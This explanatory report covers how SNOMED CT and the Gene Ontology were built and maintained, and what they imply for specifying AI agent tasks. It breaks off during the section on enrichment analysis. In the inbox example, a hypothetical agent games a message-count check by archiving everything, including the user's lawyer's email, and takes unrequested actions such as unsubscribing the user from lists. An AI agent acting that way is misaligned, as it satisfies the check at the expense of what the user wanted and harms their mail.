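# SNOMED CT and the Gene Ontology: where hand-encoded knowledge scaled, and what that implies for specifying agent tasks

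## What are SNOMED CT and the Gene Ontology, and why do they matter for specifying tasks?

SNOMED CT is a clinical terminology, a coded list of the diseases, findings, procedures, body parts and other things that clinicians record about patients. The Gene Ontology (GO) is a vocabulary for what genes do, which lets biologists describe genes from any organism in the same words. People wrote both largely by hand, one item at a time, and both are still widely used more than twenty years after they took their present form. Each is an ontology in the computing sense, a maintained list of the kinds of things in a domain, with relations between them that a computer can use.

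SNOMED CT and GO are relevant to specifying tasks for AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that carry out tasks through software such as an email account or a code editor. Before anyone can check an agent's work, or reward it in training, someone has to write down what counts as doing the task correctly. This requires making a knowledgeable person's understanding explicit. Computer scientists have attempted this since the 1970s and have mostly found it slow and expensive. SNOMED CT and GO are among the few large attempts that have lasted.

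### One entry from each

An item of an ontology is an entry. SNOMED CT calls its entries concepts and GO calls them terms.

The GO term GO:0003700 is named "DNA-binding transcription factor activity". Its written definition describes how certain proteins regulate the transcription of genes (the copying of DNA into RNA) by binding to a specific DNA sequence in the genes' control regions. Its parent term is "transcription regulator activity". *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Gene Ontology Consortium, 2025) uses this pair to explain the is-a relation, which means that everything of one kind is also of a more general kind. Every DNA-binding transcription factor activity is therefore a transcription regulator activity. The parent term has its own parent, and so on up to a root.

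Is-a relations save a great deal of writing because a program can follow them upwards from a specific term to more general ones. If a biologist records that a protein has DNA-binding transcription factor activity, a colleague who searches for all transcription regulators will find that protein, although nobody recorded the more general fact. The most common of GO's other relations, part-of, lets editors break a pathway into steps or a cell compartment into components.

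Agrawal (2018), in *Evaluating lexical similarity and modeling discrepancies in the procedure hierarchy*, describes the SNOMED CT concept "Tarsometatarsal arthrodesis, transverse, with osteotomy as for flatfoot correction (procedure)", an operation for flat feet in which the surgeon fuses joints in the middle of the foot and also cuts bone. This long name is the concept's fully specified name, meant to distinguish it from every other concept. Clinicians usually see a preferred term, and a concept can also have several synonyms. A very similar concept covers the midtarsal joint, a little further back in the foot, and Agrawal lists the pair under the identifiers 40742006 and 66607001.

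The flatfoot operation has two parents, "Osteotomy" (the cutting of bone) and "Tarsometatarsal arthrodesis, transverse" (the joint fusion without the bone cutting). A hospital that searches its records for either parent will therefore find patients who had this operation.

This concept is defined by pairs of attributes and values, rather than in sentences like GO:0003700. The pairs are arranged in two groups. The first gives the method as fusion and the site as the tarsometatarsal joint. The second gives the method as osteotomy and the site as bone. A surgeon would find this definition thin because it leaves out how to do the operation, on whom, and when to stop. But a computer can use it to tell the operation from others and place it among them, because SNOMED CT's editors write such definitions in a description logic, a restricted formal language in which a program can derive is-a relations.

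Besides its vocabulary of terms, GO has a second layer made of annotations. An annotation is a recorded statement, with its evidence, that a gene product (usually a protein, sometimes an RNA molecule) has the function named by a GO term. For example, an annotation linking the term GO:0003700 to p53, a human protein well known from cancer research, is a claim that p53 has that function. The claim can be wrong even if the term and its definition are correct, because the term doesn't refer to any particular protein. SNOMED CT has no such layer. The equivalent statements, such as that a particular patient had a particular operation, are in the records of hospitals and doctors' surgeries, where clinicians and coding staff enter them.

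Trained, paid specialists called curators write and review this material. A GO curator reads a published experiment and decides which terms it supports.

### Origins and present size

SNOMED CT descends from the Systematized Nomenclature of Pathology (SNOP), which the College of American Pathologists published in 1965 and expanded ten years later into the Systematized Nomenclature of Medicine (SNOMED). Agrawal dates later versions to 1979 and 1993, and SNOMED RT (for "reference terminology") to 2000. Meanwhile, Britain had developed Clinical Terms Version 3 (CTV3) from a coding scheme for general practice. Merging SNOMED RT with CTV3 produced the first SNOMED CT in 2002. Agrawal gives the name of the root concept as "SNOMED CT Concept (SNOMED RT + CTV3)", which reflected the merger. SNOMED International now owns SNOMED CT.

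GO is younger and met a more pressing need. In the late 1990s, the first complete genomes of animals and fungi showed biologists that very different organisms share many of their genes. What a researcher learned about a yeast gene might well hold for its counterpart in a mouse. But each organism's database used its own terms to describe gene function, which made searching across them impractical. *Gene Ontology* (Ashburner et al., 2000) set out a shared vocabulary that the groups running the fruit fly, budding yeast and mouse databases had started to build together.

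The Gene Ontology (GO) is still divided into its original three parts. A molecular function is something a single gene product does, such as binding DNA. A cellular component is where the gene product does this, or the complex it belongs to. A biological process is the larger programme the activity contributes to, such as copying DNA before a cell divides. According to *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*, GO had 39,906 terms in July 2025, of which 10,155 were for molecular functions, 4,052 for cellular components and 25,699 for biological processes.

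The total has since fallen to 38,263 terms, according to Gene Ontology's *Important* (2026), the notice for the release of 19 June 2026. Between November 2022 and July 2025, GO's editors added 768 terms and withdrew 4,173. Many of the withdrawn terms were redundant or did not fit GO's definition of a biological process.

GO has far more annotations than terms. The June 2026 release has 14,736,040 annotations, covering 1,750,636 gene products from 171 species. Curators wrote only a minority of these from experiments. In July 2025, 1,135,364 annotations had direct experimental support, drawn from more than 185,000 publications. Even allowing for the year between the two counts, that is well under a tenth of the total. The others rest on less direct evidence, such as the known function of a related gene in another species, and computational pipelines produce many of them. "Largely by hand" therefore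 describes GO's vocabulary and the experimental core of its annotations, but not the annotations as a whole.

SNOMED CT's vocabulary is about ten times the size of GO's. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Managed Service* (2025) gives 374,672 active concepts for the July 2025 International Edition, the version common to all countries. Those concepts had 1,370,224 active descriptions (names and synonyms, between three and four per concept on average) and 1,304,151 active relationships. The United States edition, which adds concepts for American use, had 382,170 concepts.

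These figures change slowly. The US National Library of Medicine distributes the terminology to American users, and its *SNOMED CT International Edition* (2026) lists an edition for every month of 2026 up to November. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026) reports that the editors added roughly 400 concepts for chromosome bands, reviewed more than 100 concepts related to alcohol, and withdrew a batch headed by "Pathogeneses" that did not conform to editorial policy.

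### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

This is remarkable because expert knowledge is hard to write down. The standard account of why comes from Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford whose group built some of the first expert systems. These programs used hand-written rules to draw conclusions in a specialist field, such as which molecule would produce a given mass spectrometer reading or which bacterium probably caused an infection. From the late 1970s, Feigenbaum argued that such programs owed their power much more to the knowledge in them than to how cleverly they reasoned. He also complained that getting the knowledge in was the slow step, a problem that became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

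The bottleneck in encoding knowledge by hand is the specialist's time, which faster computers do not increase. An engineer interviews a specialist, writes down some rules, and runs the program on a case. When the answer is wrong, the specialist can often say so at once but has trouble saying which rule would have prevented it, because specialists have never had to put much of what they know into words. The engineer adds a rule or an exception, but the next case reveals another gap, and the new rule may change a conclusion that used to be right.

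Cyc is the best-known attempt to get through the bottleneck by persistence. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and from the mid-1990s led it at his own company, Cycorp, until his death in 2023. He wanted to write down common sense, the things everybody knows and encyclopedias leave out, in formal logic until the program knew enough to learn the rest by reading. Yuxi Liu (2025) estimates in *Cyc*, a history of the project, that it produced about 30 million assertions and took some $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. Cycorp found paying customers for particular applications. But the program never reached the point where it could teach itself, though Lenat more than once thought it was near, and Liu judges the project a failure.

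SNOMED CT and GO are both much smaller than Cyc, the project that fell short. Cyc has 30 million assertions and SNOMED CT has 1.3 million relationships, which is a wide gap even though the units differ and the comparison is rough. The amount of knowledge encoded therefore doesn't explain why SNOMED CT and GO kept going. Their aims were narrower from the start, and a partial version was useful. A few thousand terms for yeast genes already help a yeast biologist, whereas Lenat's plan could deliver its full benefit only if the whole system worked together.

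### What a task specification has to do

In this report, a task specification is a statement of what counts as doing a task correctly, precise enough to check or reward an agent's work. Some tasks are easy to specify. The instruction "Move every message from this sender that arrived before 1 March into this folder" is almost a complete specification already, because a short program can check the mailbox afterwards to confirm whether the agent did it.

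"Tidy up my inbox," by contrast, is an open-ended agent task, meaning one that a person gives to an agent in ordinary language and whose acceptable results and side effects nobody can list in advance. One user who types those words wants the newsletters gone, while another wants everything sorted into folders and nothing deleted. If a check counts the messages left in the inbox, an agent can get full marks by archiving them all, including this morning's note from the user's lawyer. Whoever wrote the check can add a rule about lawyers, but the agent may then unsubscribe the user from a mailing list that also carried security alerts, or mark as read forty messages that the user had kept unread as a to-do list. They can add rules for these too, but the next user's inbox will contain something that none of the rules cover.

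This is Feigenbaum's loop again, with the user in place of the specialist. The user can recognize a wrong result when they see it, but could not have written the rule beforehand.

An ontology could help with part of tidying an inbox by defining "newsletter", "receipt" and "unsubscribe" and the is-a relations between them, so that a rule about bulk mail automatically covered newsletters. Curators in Cambridge and California can look at the same experiment and correct each other about whether p53 binds DNA, because the answer is the same for everyone. But what counts as a tidy inbox depends almost entirely on the user, so an ontology could not settle whether a particular user wants to keep a particular newsletter.

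SNOMED CT and GO look like exceptions to the bottleneck, and whether tasks of this sort could be exceptions too depends on why the ontologies lasted. If they lasted because somebody paid curators for decades, a company or government that cared enough could pay for task specifications in the same way. If they lasted because their users could tolerate some mistakes, much depends on how much harm an agent's mistake would do. If they lasted because they cover kinds of things that don't change while people argue about how to describe them, money will help much less. These explanations are compatible, and the truth is probably a mixture of them.

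SNOMED CT and the Gene Ontology are best described as partial successes. Both have outlived most projects of their kind, and people rely on them. But outside researchers have documented errors in both, and their makers still disagree about how to model some basic things. They have also achieved less than the expert systems aimed for. For example, SNOMED CT lets a surgeon record a flatfoot operation so that any hospital can find it again, but the surgeon still decides whether to operate.

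## How does a SNOMED CT definition place a concept in the hierarchy?

For much of SNOMED CT, editors write down what distinguishes a concept, and a program called a classifier works out which more general concepts it belongs under. This is less laborious than typing in every parent of every concept by hand, including the two parents of the flatfoot operation.

*Appendix D*, a set of worked examples in SNOMED International's technical documentation, shows this with "Laparoscopic repair of hernia", a keyhole operation. The concept's author gave it one parent, "Procedure", and three attributes: the method is repair, the thing repaired is a hernial opening, and the access device is a laparoscope. The classifier compared this definition with the others and replaced "Procedure" with four closer parents: "Hernia repair", "Laparoscopic procedure", "Endoscopic operation" and "Surgical repair procedure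 by device". The concept's author did not have to remember that every laparoscopic repair is also an endoscopic operation.

SNOMED International publishes both the author's version, called the stated view, and the classifier's output, called the inferred view. The stated view is a set of axioms (formal statements) in the Web Ontology Language (OWL), a standard format for ontologies. The inferred view is a table of relationships that lists only each concept's nearest parents.

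According to SNOMED International's *Stated and Inferred Concept Definitions*, anyone who adds concepts or runs a classifier needs the stated view, while software that displays or searches the hierarchy needs the inferred one. A doctor doesn't need to see either view. If she picks "Laparoscopic repair of hernia" from a list in her record system, a later search for endoscopic operations finds her patient because the classifier has inferred that the repair is an endoscopic operation.

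### Attributes and relationship groups

An attribute is a named relation between the concept being defined and another concept. Definitions of disorders rely heavily on the attributes finding site, which gives the part of the body, and associated morphology, which gives the kind of abnormal change there, such as inflammation, an ulcer or a fracture.

Some parts of SNOMED CT don't use attributes. In *Structural Patterns under X-Rays*, López-García and Schulz (2016) examined the stated view of the January 2015 release and counted 29 attributes among procedures and 16 among clinical findings. But ten of the 18 branches they studied, including organisms and substances, had no attributes. Those branches held more than a quarter of all concepts, and editors had entered every is-a relation in them by hand. Editors have since extended attributes to some of this material. For example, SNOMED International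 reports that the July 2026 release has new modelling for eight observable entities (things a clinician can measure), including blood viscosity.

When a concept has two sites and two morphologies, a relationship group, also known as a role group, ties each morphology to its own site. Without groups, the definition of an imaginary disorder that combines an inflamed appendix with a stomach ulcer would also fit an ulcer of the appendix combined with an inflamed stomach. Find-A-Code's *Acute appendicitis with appendix abscess 266439004*, a page from a commercial code-lookup service, lists four groups for a real concept. One pairs an abscess with the appendix, another pairs acute inflammation with the appendix, and the other two record that the condition has a sudden or short course and that it is due to appendicitis.

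In logical terms, a group is one more relation wrapped around the attributes inside it, but the meaning of that relation is less clear. Schulz, Suntisrivaraporn and colleagues (2008), in *SNOMED reaching its adolescence*, noted that in most cases it means "has as a part". For example, the flatfoot operation has one part that is a joint fusion and another that is a cut in bone. However, they could see no reason for the group in "Bronchial suction", which has a single method and a single site. Editors still revise their use of groups. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT June 2026 International Edition* (2026) describes a change to one set of stoma procedures, in which a surgeon brings an organ such as the bowel out through the body wall. Editors reduced the number of groups in these procedures from two to one.

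### Primitive and fully defined concepts

The author also has to judge whether a definition is complete. A definition normally includes an attribute only if it holds for every instance of the concept. For example, every fracture of the femur involves a fracture. A concept is fully defined if its attributes together also separate it from everything else, and primitive if they don't. In *Definition Status*, SNOMED International now prefers "sufficiently defined" to "fully defined", but the older term is still common.

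Appendicitis is fully defined, because any disorder that consists of inflammation in the appendix is appendicitis or a kind of appendicitis. "Atypical appendicitis" is primitive, because it has the same site and morphology and nothing in its definition captures "atypical". A program that reads only the attributes cannot distinguish it from any other appendicitis. *What does it mean if a concept is fully-defined or primitive* (2015), from IHTSDO (now SNOMED International), explains that the labels "fully defined" and "primitive" describe a concept's current definition, not the disease. An editor who found a way to express "atypical" in attributes could make the concept fully defined.

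The classifier can automatically file new concepts under a fully defined concept, but under a primitive concept it can file only those an author has explicitly placed there and their descendants. For example, it will put the primitive concept "Atypical appendicitis" under any fully defined concept whose conditions it meets, but it will not work out on its own which other concepts are types of atypical appendicitis.

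About 23% of SNOMED CT concepts appear to have been fully defined in January 2012. *The Incredible ELK*, a paper by Kazakov, Krötzsch and Simančík on the ELK classifier, reports that the release had 294,469 concepts, 66,507 two-way axioms (the form a full definition takes) and 227,961 one-way axioms. The estimate assumes that every concept except the root had exactly one axiom, which is consistent with the total number of axioms being one fewer than the number of concepts. The share may well have changed since, because editors have spent more than a decade completing definitions. SNOMED International's release notes for July 2026 do not give the current share, but anyone with the release files can count it, since each concept carries a definition status.

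The distinction between fully defined and primitive concepts matters when writing a task specification. An instruction to move one sender's messages into a folder fully defines success, while "a tidy inbox" is closer to a primitive concept. SNOMED CT can work with a large proportion of primitive concepts because an editor only has to enter the missing links once. An agent produces a new result each time, so nobody can link its results to "tidy" in advance.

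### How the classifier handles appendicitis

Appendicitis shows the whole process in a few lines, if the definitions are simplified a little. Suppose that the authors have written three statements:

- **A.** Appendicitis ≡ Disorder ⊓ ∃site.Appendix ⊓ ∃morphology.Inflammation
- **B.** Inflammation of intestine ≡ Disorder ⊓ ∃site.Intestine ⊓ ∃morphology.Inflammation
- **C.** Appendix ⊑ Intestine

The sign ⊑ means "is a kind of", and ≡ means this holds in both directions. ⊓ means "and", and ∃site.Appendix means "has some site that is an appendix". In words, appendicitis is a disorder that is located in the appendix and has inflammation as its morphology, and anything that fits this description is appendicitis. Inflammation of the intestine is defined the same way, with the intestine as the site.

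Statement C uses an is-a relation even though the appendix is a part of the intestine, not a kind of intestine. This works because SNOMED CT uses sites such as "Kidney structure", which covers the kidney and any of its parts, so is-a relations between sites can represent part-of relations. *Replacing SEP-Triplets in SNOMED CT using Tractable Description Logic Operators* (Suntisrivaraporn, Baader and colleagues, 2007) describes this approach.

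Nobody has stated that appendicitis is an inflammation of the intestine. A classifier using the inference rules that Kazakov and colleagues set out would derive it like this:

| Step | New statement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Appendicitis ⊑ Appendicitis | Everything is a kind of itself |
| 2 | Appendicitis ⊑ Disorder ⊓ ∃site.Appendix ⊓ ∃morphology.Inflammation | Statement A, read left to right |
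| 3 | Appendicitis ⊑ Disorder; Appendicitis ⊑ ∃site.Appendix; Appendicitis ⊑ ∃morphology.Inflammation | Splitting step 2 at each "and" |
| 4 | Appendix ⊑ Intestine | Statement C |
| 5 | Appendicitis ⊑ ∃site.Intestine | Replacing the site in step 3 with the more general site in step 4 |
| 6 | Appendicitis ⊑ Disorder ⊓ ∃site.Intestine ⊓ ∃morphology.Inflammation | Joining the pieces again |
| 7 | Appendicitis ⊑ Inflammation of intestine | Statement B, read right to left |

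Step 7 depends on the full definition of "Inflammation of intestine". If the author had left that concept primitive, statement B would hold only from left to right. The classifier would still find every condition met at step 6, but it could not draw the conclusion in step 7.

The rules for steps 5 and 6 also restrict the classifier to building combined expressions that already occur in a definition or in the question being asked. Without this restriction, it could keep combining expressions forever, producing true but useless statements.

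The real entry differs in its details. Find-A-Code's *Appendicitis 74400008* lists appendicitis under both "Inflammation of large intestine" and "Disorder of appendix". It gives the morphology as "Inflammatory morphology", where SNOMED International's illustration has "Inflammation". Site and morphology also sit inside a relationship group, so the classifier must apply steps 3 to 6 to the group's contents before it can compare the whole concepts, but the reasoning is otherwise the same.

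### Why the language is so small

SNOMED CT's definitions are written in a description logic from the EL family, and the example uses almost all of its features. Basic EL lets an author join conditions with "and", require that a concept have some relation to another concept, and refer to the most general concept, under which everything falls. Extended versions add a few features, such as statements that one relation is a special case of another. EL has no "not" and no "or", and it cannot require that all of a concept's sites be of a certain kind.

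These omissions keep classification fast. If a language allows "or", a program may have to try each alternative in turn, and thirty independent choices between two options make more than a billion combinations. An EL classifier just adds statements until no rule produces a new one, so it never has to try alternatives and backtrack.

The rules can derive only a limited number of statements because they never create new concept expressions. If the terminology contains *c* different expressions, counting those inside definitions, and *r* relations, the rules can derive at most *c*² is-a statements and *c*²*r* statements that link two expressions by a relation. The work therefore grows polynomially, as a fixed power of the terminology's size, rather than doubling with each added concept.

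A polynomial-time algorithm can still be too slow to classify SNOMED CT. Kazakov and colleagues calculate that testing every pair among 300,000 concepts, at one millisecond each, would take about 25,000 hours, or nearly three years. Their classifier avoids this by deriving only is-a relations that hold. SNOMED CT had about 5 million of these, less than 0.01% of the possible pairs.

On a four-core laptop, ELK classified the whole January 2012 release in 5.1 seconds, or 9.3 seconds including loading. Another EL classifier, jcel, took nearly eleven minutes on the same machine. HermiT, which handles much richer logics, had not finished after half an hour. The July 2025 release has about a quarter more concepts than the one tested, so the exact times are out of date, but ELK was fast enough to handle a much larger release. Its speed also lets an editor who changes a definition see the consequences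 almost at once.

Some medical concepts need more than EL can express. Schulz, Markó and Suntisrivaraporn (2008), in *Formal representation of complex SNOMED CT expressions*, examined concepts such as concussion of the brain without loss of consciousness. An author working in EL can define the concussion but cannot state that there was no loss of consciousness.

"Or" is less of a problem, because separate statements can express part of its meaning. SNOMED International gives the example of secondary diabetes, which may be due to a substance or to another disease. An author can write one axiom that makes diabetes caused by a substance a kind of secondary diabetes, and a second that does the same for diabetes due to another disease. A case that fits either description is then classified as secondary diabetes. The author still cannot state that every case of secondary diabetes must be one or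 the other.

Rector and Brandt (2008), in *Why Do It the Hard Way?*, argued that SNOMED CT should move to a more expressive logic. In their view, the original restrictions reflected the computers and tools of an earlier period, and a richer language would make many of SNOMED's known difficulties easier to deal with. SNOMED International, which runs the terminology, reports that in initial tests a classifier called Konclude processed a version of SNOMED CT with negation and "only" conditions about as fast as existing EL classifiers. This weakens the objection that a richer logic would be too slow, though performance could change once editors used the new features heavily. The lack of negation would be a bigger problem for task specifications, because so many of their rules are prohibitions ("don't delete anything unread").

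### What the classifier adds, and what it spreads

SNOMED CT has five million is-a relations for some 294,000 concepts, so each concept has on average about 17 more general concepts above it, counting distant ancestors as well as parents. Editors typed some of these links themselves, but no team could keep the full set correct by hand.

The classifier also keeps the hierarchy consistent with the definitions. A link that an editor enters by hand to a fully defined parent is redundant while the definitions support it and may become wrong if they change. In the June 2026 remodelling of stoma procedures, editors therefore replaced fully defined parents in the stated view with the nearest primitive ancestor where necessary, and left the classifier to infer the rest.

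But the same mechanism spreads mistakes. If an editor mistakenly filed the appendix under stomach structures, the classifier's next run would place appendicitis and its more specific forms, such as suppurative appendicitis, under inflammation of the stomach. A hospital that searched its records for stomach inflammation would then get back all its appendicitis patients, even though the definitions of those disorders were correct. If someone noticed the bad link and corrected it, the next run would put all the disorders back in the right place.

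Schulz and colleagues found a real case of this kind in 2008. SNOMED CT placed "Bacterium" under "Infectious agent", so every species of bacterium counted as an infectious agent, including those that don't infect people.

The classifier could not have flagged the problem. To detect a contradiction, it would need statements that two kinds never overlap, for example that nothing is both a stomach and an appendix. López-García and Schulz point out that SNOMED CT had no such statements. They do not seem to have been left out to keep classification fast. When Kazakov and colleagues experimentally declared all roughly 200,000 of the most specific concepts mutually exclusive, ELK took about as long as before.

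### Combining concepts when recording a patient

The concepts described so far are pre-coordinated, meaning that editors created them in advance and gave each an identifier. Editors cannot create a concept for every detail that a clinician might want to record. In 2008, asthma allowed 12 values for its course and six for its severity, which makes 72 combinations without counting causes. SNOMED CT therefore also permits post-coordination, in which a user or a record system builds an expression from existing concepts at the time of recording.

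SNOMED International gives the example of an ulcer on the front wall of the fundus, the upper part of the stomach. The expression describes it as a disease with the morphology "Ulcer" and the site "Anterior wall of fundus of stomach". "Gastric ulcer" is fully defined as an ulcer in a stomach structure. Since this wall is a stomach structure, a classifier places the new expression under "Gastric ulcer", even though no editor has seen it.

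All gastric ulcers involve the gastric mucosa, the lining of the stomach, but the expression gives its site only as the front wall, so a search for disorders of the mucosa will miss it. If the definition of gastric ulcer required the mucosa as the site, the expression would no longer qualify as a gastric ulcer. SNOMED International illustrates a solution that keeps the broad definition as the test and adds the mucosa as a separate fact about gastric ulcers. Anything that passes the test then inherits the fact. SNOMED International's *Concept Definitions Represented in OWL* explains that the stated view moved to OWL because SNOMED CT's old file of stated relationships had no good way to hold definitions with added facts like this.

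Post-coordination moves work from the editors to whoever runs the record system. With pre-coordinated concepts, the system can look up ancestors in the published table. To search or analyse post-coordinated expressions, it also needs the stated view and a classifier to place each new expression in the hierarchy.

It also removes the editor who would have caught a nonsensical combination. Schulz and colleagues noticed that SNOMED CT allowed any severity for "Severe asthma", because the concept's definition did not use the severity attribute. A user could therefore record severe asthma with a severity of "Mild". Adding "Severe" to the definition would not have prevented this unless the classifier also had a statement that nothing can be both mild and severe.

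## How does a published experiment become a Gene Ontology annotation?

A GO annotation is a claim that a gene product has a particular function, and the strongest evidence for it is usually a published experiment.

### Reading the paper

An imaginary paper describes three experiments on a yeast protein. The researchers attached a fluorescent tag to the protein and saw it glow in the nucleolus, a dense region inside the cell nucleus. They purified the protein and found that it cuts RNA. They also deleted its gene, and the yeast cells then made fewer ribosomes, the structures that build proteins.

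A curator could get three annotations from this paper, one for each aspect of GO:

| Finding | Aspect | Term | Relation | Evidence code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tagged protein glows in the nucleolus | Cellular component | Nucleolus | Located in | IDA (direct assay) |
| The purified protein cuts RNA | Molecular function | RNA nuclease activity | Enables | IDA (direct assay) |
| Cells without the gene make fewer ribosomes | Biological process | Ribosome biogenesis | Involved in | IMP (mutant phenotype) |

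The European Bioinformatics Institute (EBI) employs curators who do this work for proteins from many species. According to EBI's *About GOA*, the curators read each paper in full, including the supplementary material, and choose the most specific term that the paper proves. If the assay shows only that the protein cuts RNA, the curator can't pick a term for cutting a particular kind of RNA, even if she suspects the protein does that in the cell. If GO has no term specific enough, she can ask the ontology's editors for a new one.

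The third annotation takes the most judgement. The protein may help to assemble ribosomes, or its loss may make the cells sick, so that they make less of everything. *The Gene Ontology resource* (Carbon, Douglass and colleagues, 2020) describes a mistake of this sort. A paper on Pdgfb, part of a growth factor, had measured DNA synthesis as a sign that cells were multiplying. The resulting annotation credited Pdgfb with a role in DNA replication, which it doesn't have. Reviewers found the mistake by looking for pairs of terms that few or no proteins should share. Pdgfb had annotations for both DNA replication and the organization of the cytoskeleton (the cell's internal scaffolding), so the reviewers rechecked the paper.

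### Evidence codes and references

Every annotation includes a reference to its source and a code for the type of evidence. Besides IDA and IMP, the experimental codes include IGI for a genetic interaction, IPI for a physical interaction and IEP for an expression pattern (when or where a gene is active). EXP covers experiments in general. The codes don't indicate the quality of an experiment, so a careful assay and a sloppy one both get IDA.

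An annotation also includes the relation between the gene product and the GO term. FlyBase (2026), the fruit fly database, gives the example of the gene product lmgA, which is "part of" the anaphase-promoting complex but "located in" the nucleus. "Part of" is the stronger claim because it means that lmgA is a component of the complex, not just that it is found in the same compartment.

The reference lets later curators re-examine the annotation. Between 2018 and 2020, curators added 13,166 articles to GO's evidence and removed 3,272. Carbon and colleagues write that articles were removed because standards of evidence in the field had risen, the annotation had been a mistake, or newer experiments had overturned the original interpretation.

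### How annotations spread to more general terms

The curator records "nucleolus" once. Programs follow the part-of relation up to "nucleus", just as they follow is-a relations, so a search for nuclear proteins also finds this one. This process, called propagation, continues up to the root of the aspect.

Curators sometimes record a more general term as well. For example, Gene Ontology's *GO FAQs* say that if researchers have seen a yeast protein in the nucleolus and also more widely in the nucleus, the curator should annotate both, although the nucleolus annotation already implies the nucleus one. The nucleus annotation records the wider observation.

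Propagation has to stop at some relations. GO also links processes by "regulates", and a protein that helps regulate DNA replication from outside the cell does not take part in copying DNA just because it regulates it. If programs treated "regulates" like "part of", they would repeat the Pdgfb mistake across many annotations.

As in SNOMED CT, a wrong link between entries spreads errors. GO used to place "protein citrullination", a chemical change to an amino acid within a protein, under "citrulline biosynthetic process", which means making free citrulline. Every protein correctly annotated with the first term therefore also appeared to make free citrulline. Carbon and colleagues report that editors have since removed the link.

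### What people do and what programs do

Reading papers is slow, and programs produce most annotations. EBI reports that more than 99% of the annotations in its own database are electronic. These annotations carry the code IEA, for "inferred from electronic annotation".

People still write many of the rules that the programs apply. For example, staff at InterPro, a database of protein families and domains (recognizable stretches of protein that often have a typical function), maintain a table that links domains to GO terms. A program then assigns those terms to every protein that contains the domain, so one human decision can produce thousands of annotations. These annotations tend to be broad, because a domain may show that a protein is a kinase, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups, without showing which process it serves. Gene Ontology cites an older EBI finding that the electronic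 annotation was on the same line of descent in the ontology as the manual one in 93% of cases.

This leverage makes the total number of annotations unstable. Gene Ontology's *March 2026 GO Release (2026-03-25) Now Available* (2026) gives 8,883,119 annotations, covering 1,703,116 gene products from 5,557 species. Three months later, the June release had 14.7 million annotations from only 171 species. The number of gene products had risen by less than 3%, so the average number of annotations per gene product rose from about 5.2 to 8.4.

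Neither release notice explains the jump, but a change in the electronic pipelines probably accounts for part of it. During 2026, Gene Ontology has been aligning its pipeline with EBI's. For everything except viruses, it has retired an old source based on keywords from UniProt, the main public protein database. It has also added annotations from newer sources. Double counting may also have contributed. For organisms with their own databases, the June release provides two versions of the annotation files, one with the organism database's identifiers and one with UniProt's. If the total includes both versions, it counts many statements twice.

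The number of species probably fell because GO reorganized its files by species after March. In March, the average species had about 300 annotated gene products, far fewer than a typical genome contains, so many species must have had very few. Gene Ontology's *Download annotations* now provides files for commonly studied organisms. For other organisms, it directs users to UniProt, which has files for about 20,000 complete proteomes (the full set of an organism's proteins), or to the American sequence database RefSeq. A species can therefore drop out of GO's count while its annotations remain available elsewhere.

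The number of experimentally supported annotations grows much more slowly than the total. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* reports a net gain of 138,461 between November 2022 and July 2025, from 996,903. Curators read roughly 15,000 new publications to make these additions. The total number of annotations rose by more than forty times that gain between March and June 2026, so it is a poor measure of how much expert knowledge people have encoded. The experimental figure also depends on a choice about what to count, since it leaves out annotations that state only that a protein binds another protein.

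### Filling gaps with family trees

Most genes in most species will never be studied experimentally. Biologists who study a human gene often rely on what others have learned about related genes in mice or yeast. The PAN-GO project (Phylogenetic Annotation using GO) turns this reasoning into a procedure.

A curator starts with the evolutionary tree of a gene family. The tips are present-day genes from up to 144 organisms, and some of them have experimental annotations. The curator uses the pattern at the tips to decide on which branch an ancestral gene gained a function, and whether any later branch lost it. A program then passes the function down to the remaining descendants. If related proteins in yeast and mice repair DNA in the same way, their common ancestor probably did too, and the human member of the family gets the annotation even if nobody has tested it. This annotation's evidence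 code is IBA, for "inferred from biological ancestor".

The curator has to watch for gene duplications in particular, because after a duplication one copy can keep the original function while the other evolves a new one. That is why a person reviews each tree, instead of a program copying functions between any two genes that look alike. A tool called TreeGrafter extends the method automatically by placing new genes on the reviewed trees, and those annotations get the electronic code IEA.

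The first version of PAN-GO's human annotations covered 82% of protein-coding genes, compared with 68% for experimental evidence alone. The second version covers 84%. A gene counts as covered if it has one annotation, which may record only where in the cell the protein is found. Just 47% of human protein-coding genes have annotations in all three aspects, which are what the protein does, where it does it, and which process it is part of.

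Coverage is lower in organisms less closely related to the animals that laboratories study most. It averages 78% of protein-coding genes in vertebrates, 54% in fungi, 43% in plants and 35% in archaea (single-celled organisms distinct from bacteria). The shortage of experiments is a bigger limit than the shortage of curation. Curators have already worked through 11,036 of the 11,952 families that have any experimental annotations, so more curation of the trees would help only a little.

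### From labels to causal statements

A standard annotation is a label on one gene product. Three proteins may all have the label "defence response" with no record of which acts on which. GO Causal Activity Models (GO-CAMs) record this by connecting the activities of different gene products with causal relations, each with its own evidence.

Carbon and colleagues show part of a model of how the roundworm *C. elegans* defends its intestine against bacteria. In the model, a phosphatase, an enzyme that removes phosphate groups, reduces the kinase activity of pmk-1 in the cytosol (the fluid part of the cell). This reduces the activity of atf-7, which controls the transcription of genes in the nucleus. A biologist could look up each of these activities and locations separately using standard annotations, but the model also lets her ask which activities lie upstream of atf-7, or what might happen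 if the phosphatase stopped working.

Curators build the models in an editor called Noctua, which checks their work as they go. A classifier of the kind SNOMED CT uses treats a missing fact as unknown, so it would not flag a causal link that lacks evidence. Noctua therefore also checks the models against a separate schema that defines what each statement must contain, so it can report missing evidence as an error.

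GO had 1,571 expert-curated pathway models in July 2025. The project reported 2,838 GO-CAMs in 2020, but only 533 of those contained any causal relation between activities, so the number of real pathway models has grown. Coverage is still small, since the 907 human models include 1,606 distinct gene products and humans have around 20,000 protein-coding genes.

The models can reveal gaps that a list of labels would not show. When PomBase, the fission yeast database, joined its models into one large network, it exposed steps where biologists know an activity occurs but not which protein performs it. The network also showed nonessential genes in the middle of apparently essential pathways, which suggests that another route exists or that the model is wrong.

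### Enrichment analysis

Many biologists use GO mainly for enrichment analysis. An experiment might produce a list of genes that became more active when cells were under stress, and the biologist wants to know what those genes have in common. For each GO term, the analysis tests whether more genes on the list are annotated with that term than expected by chance.

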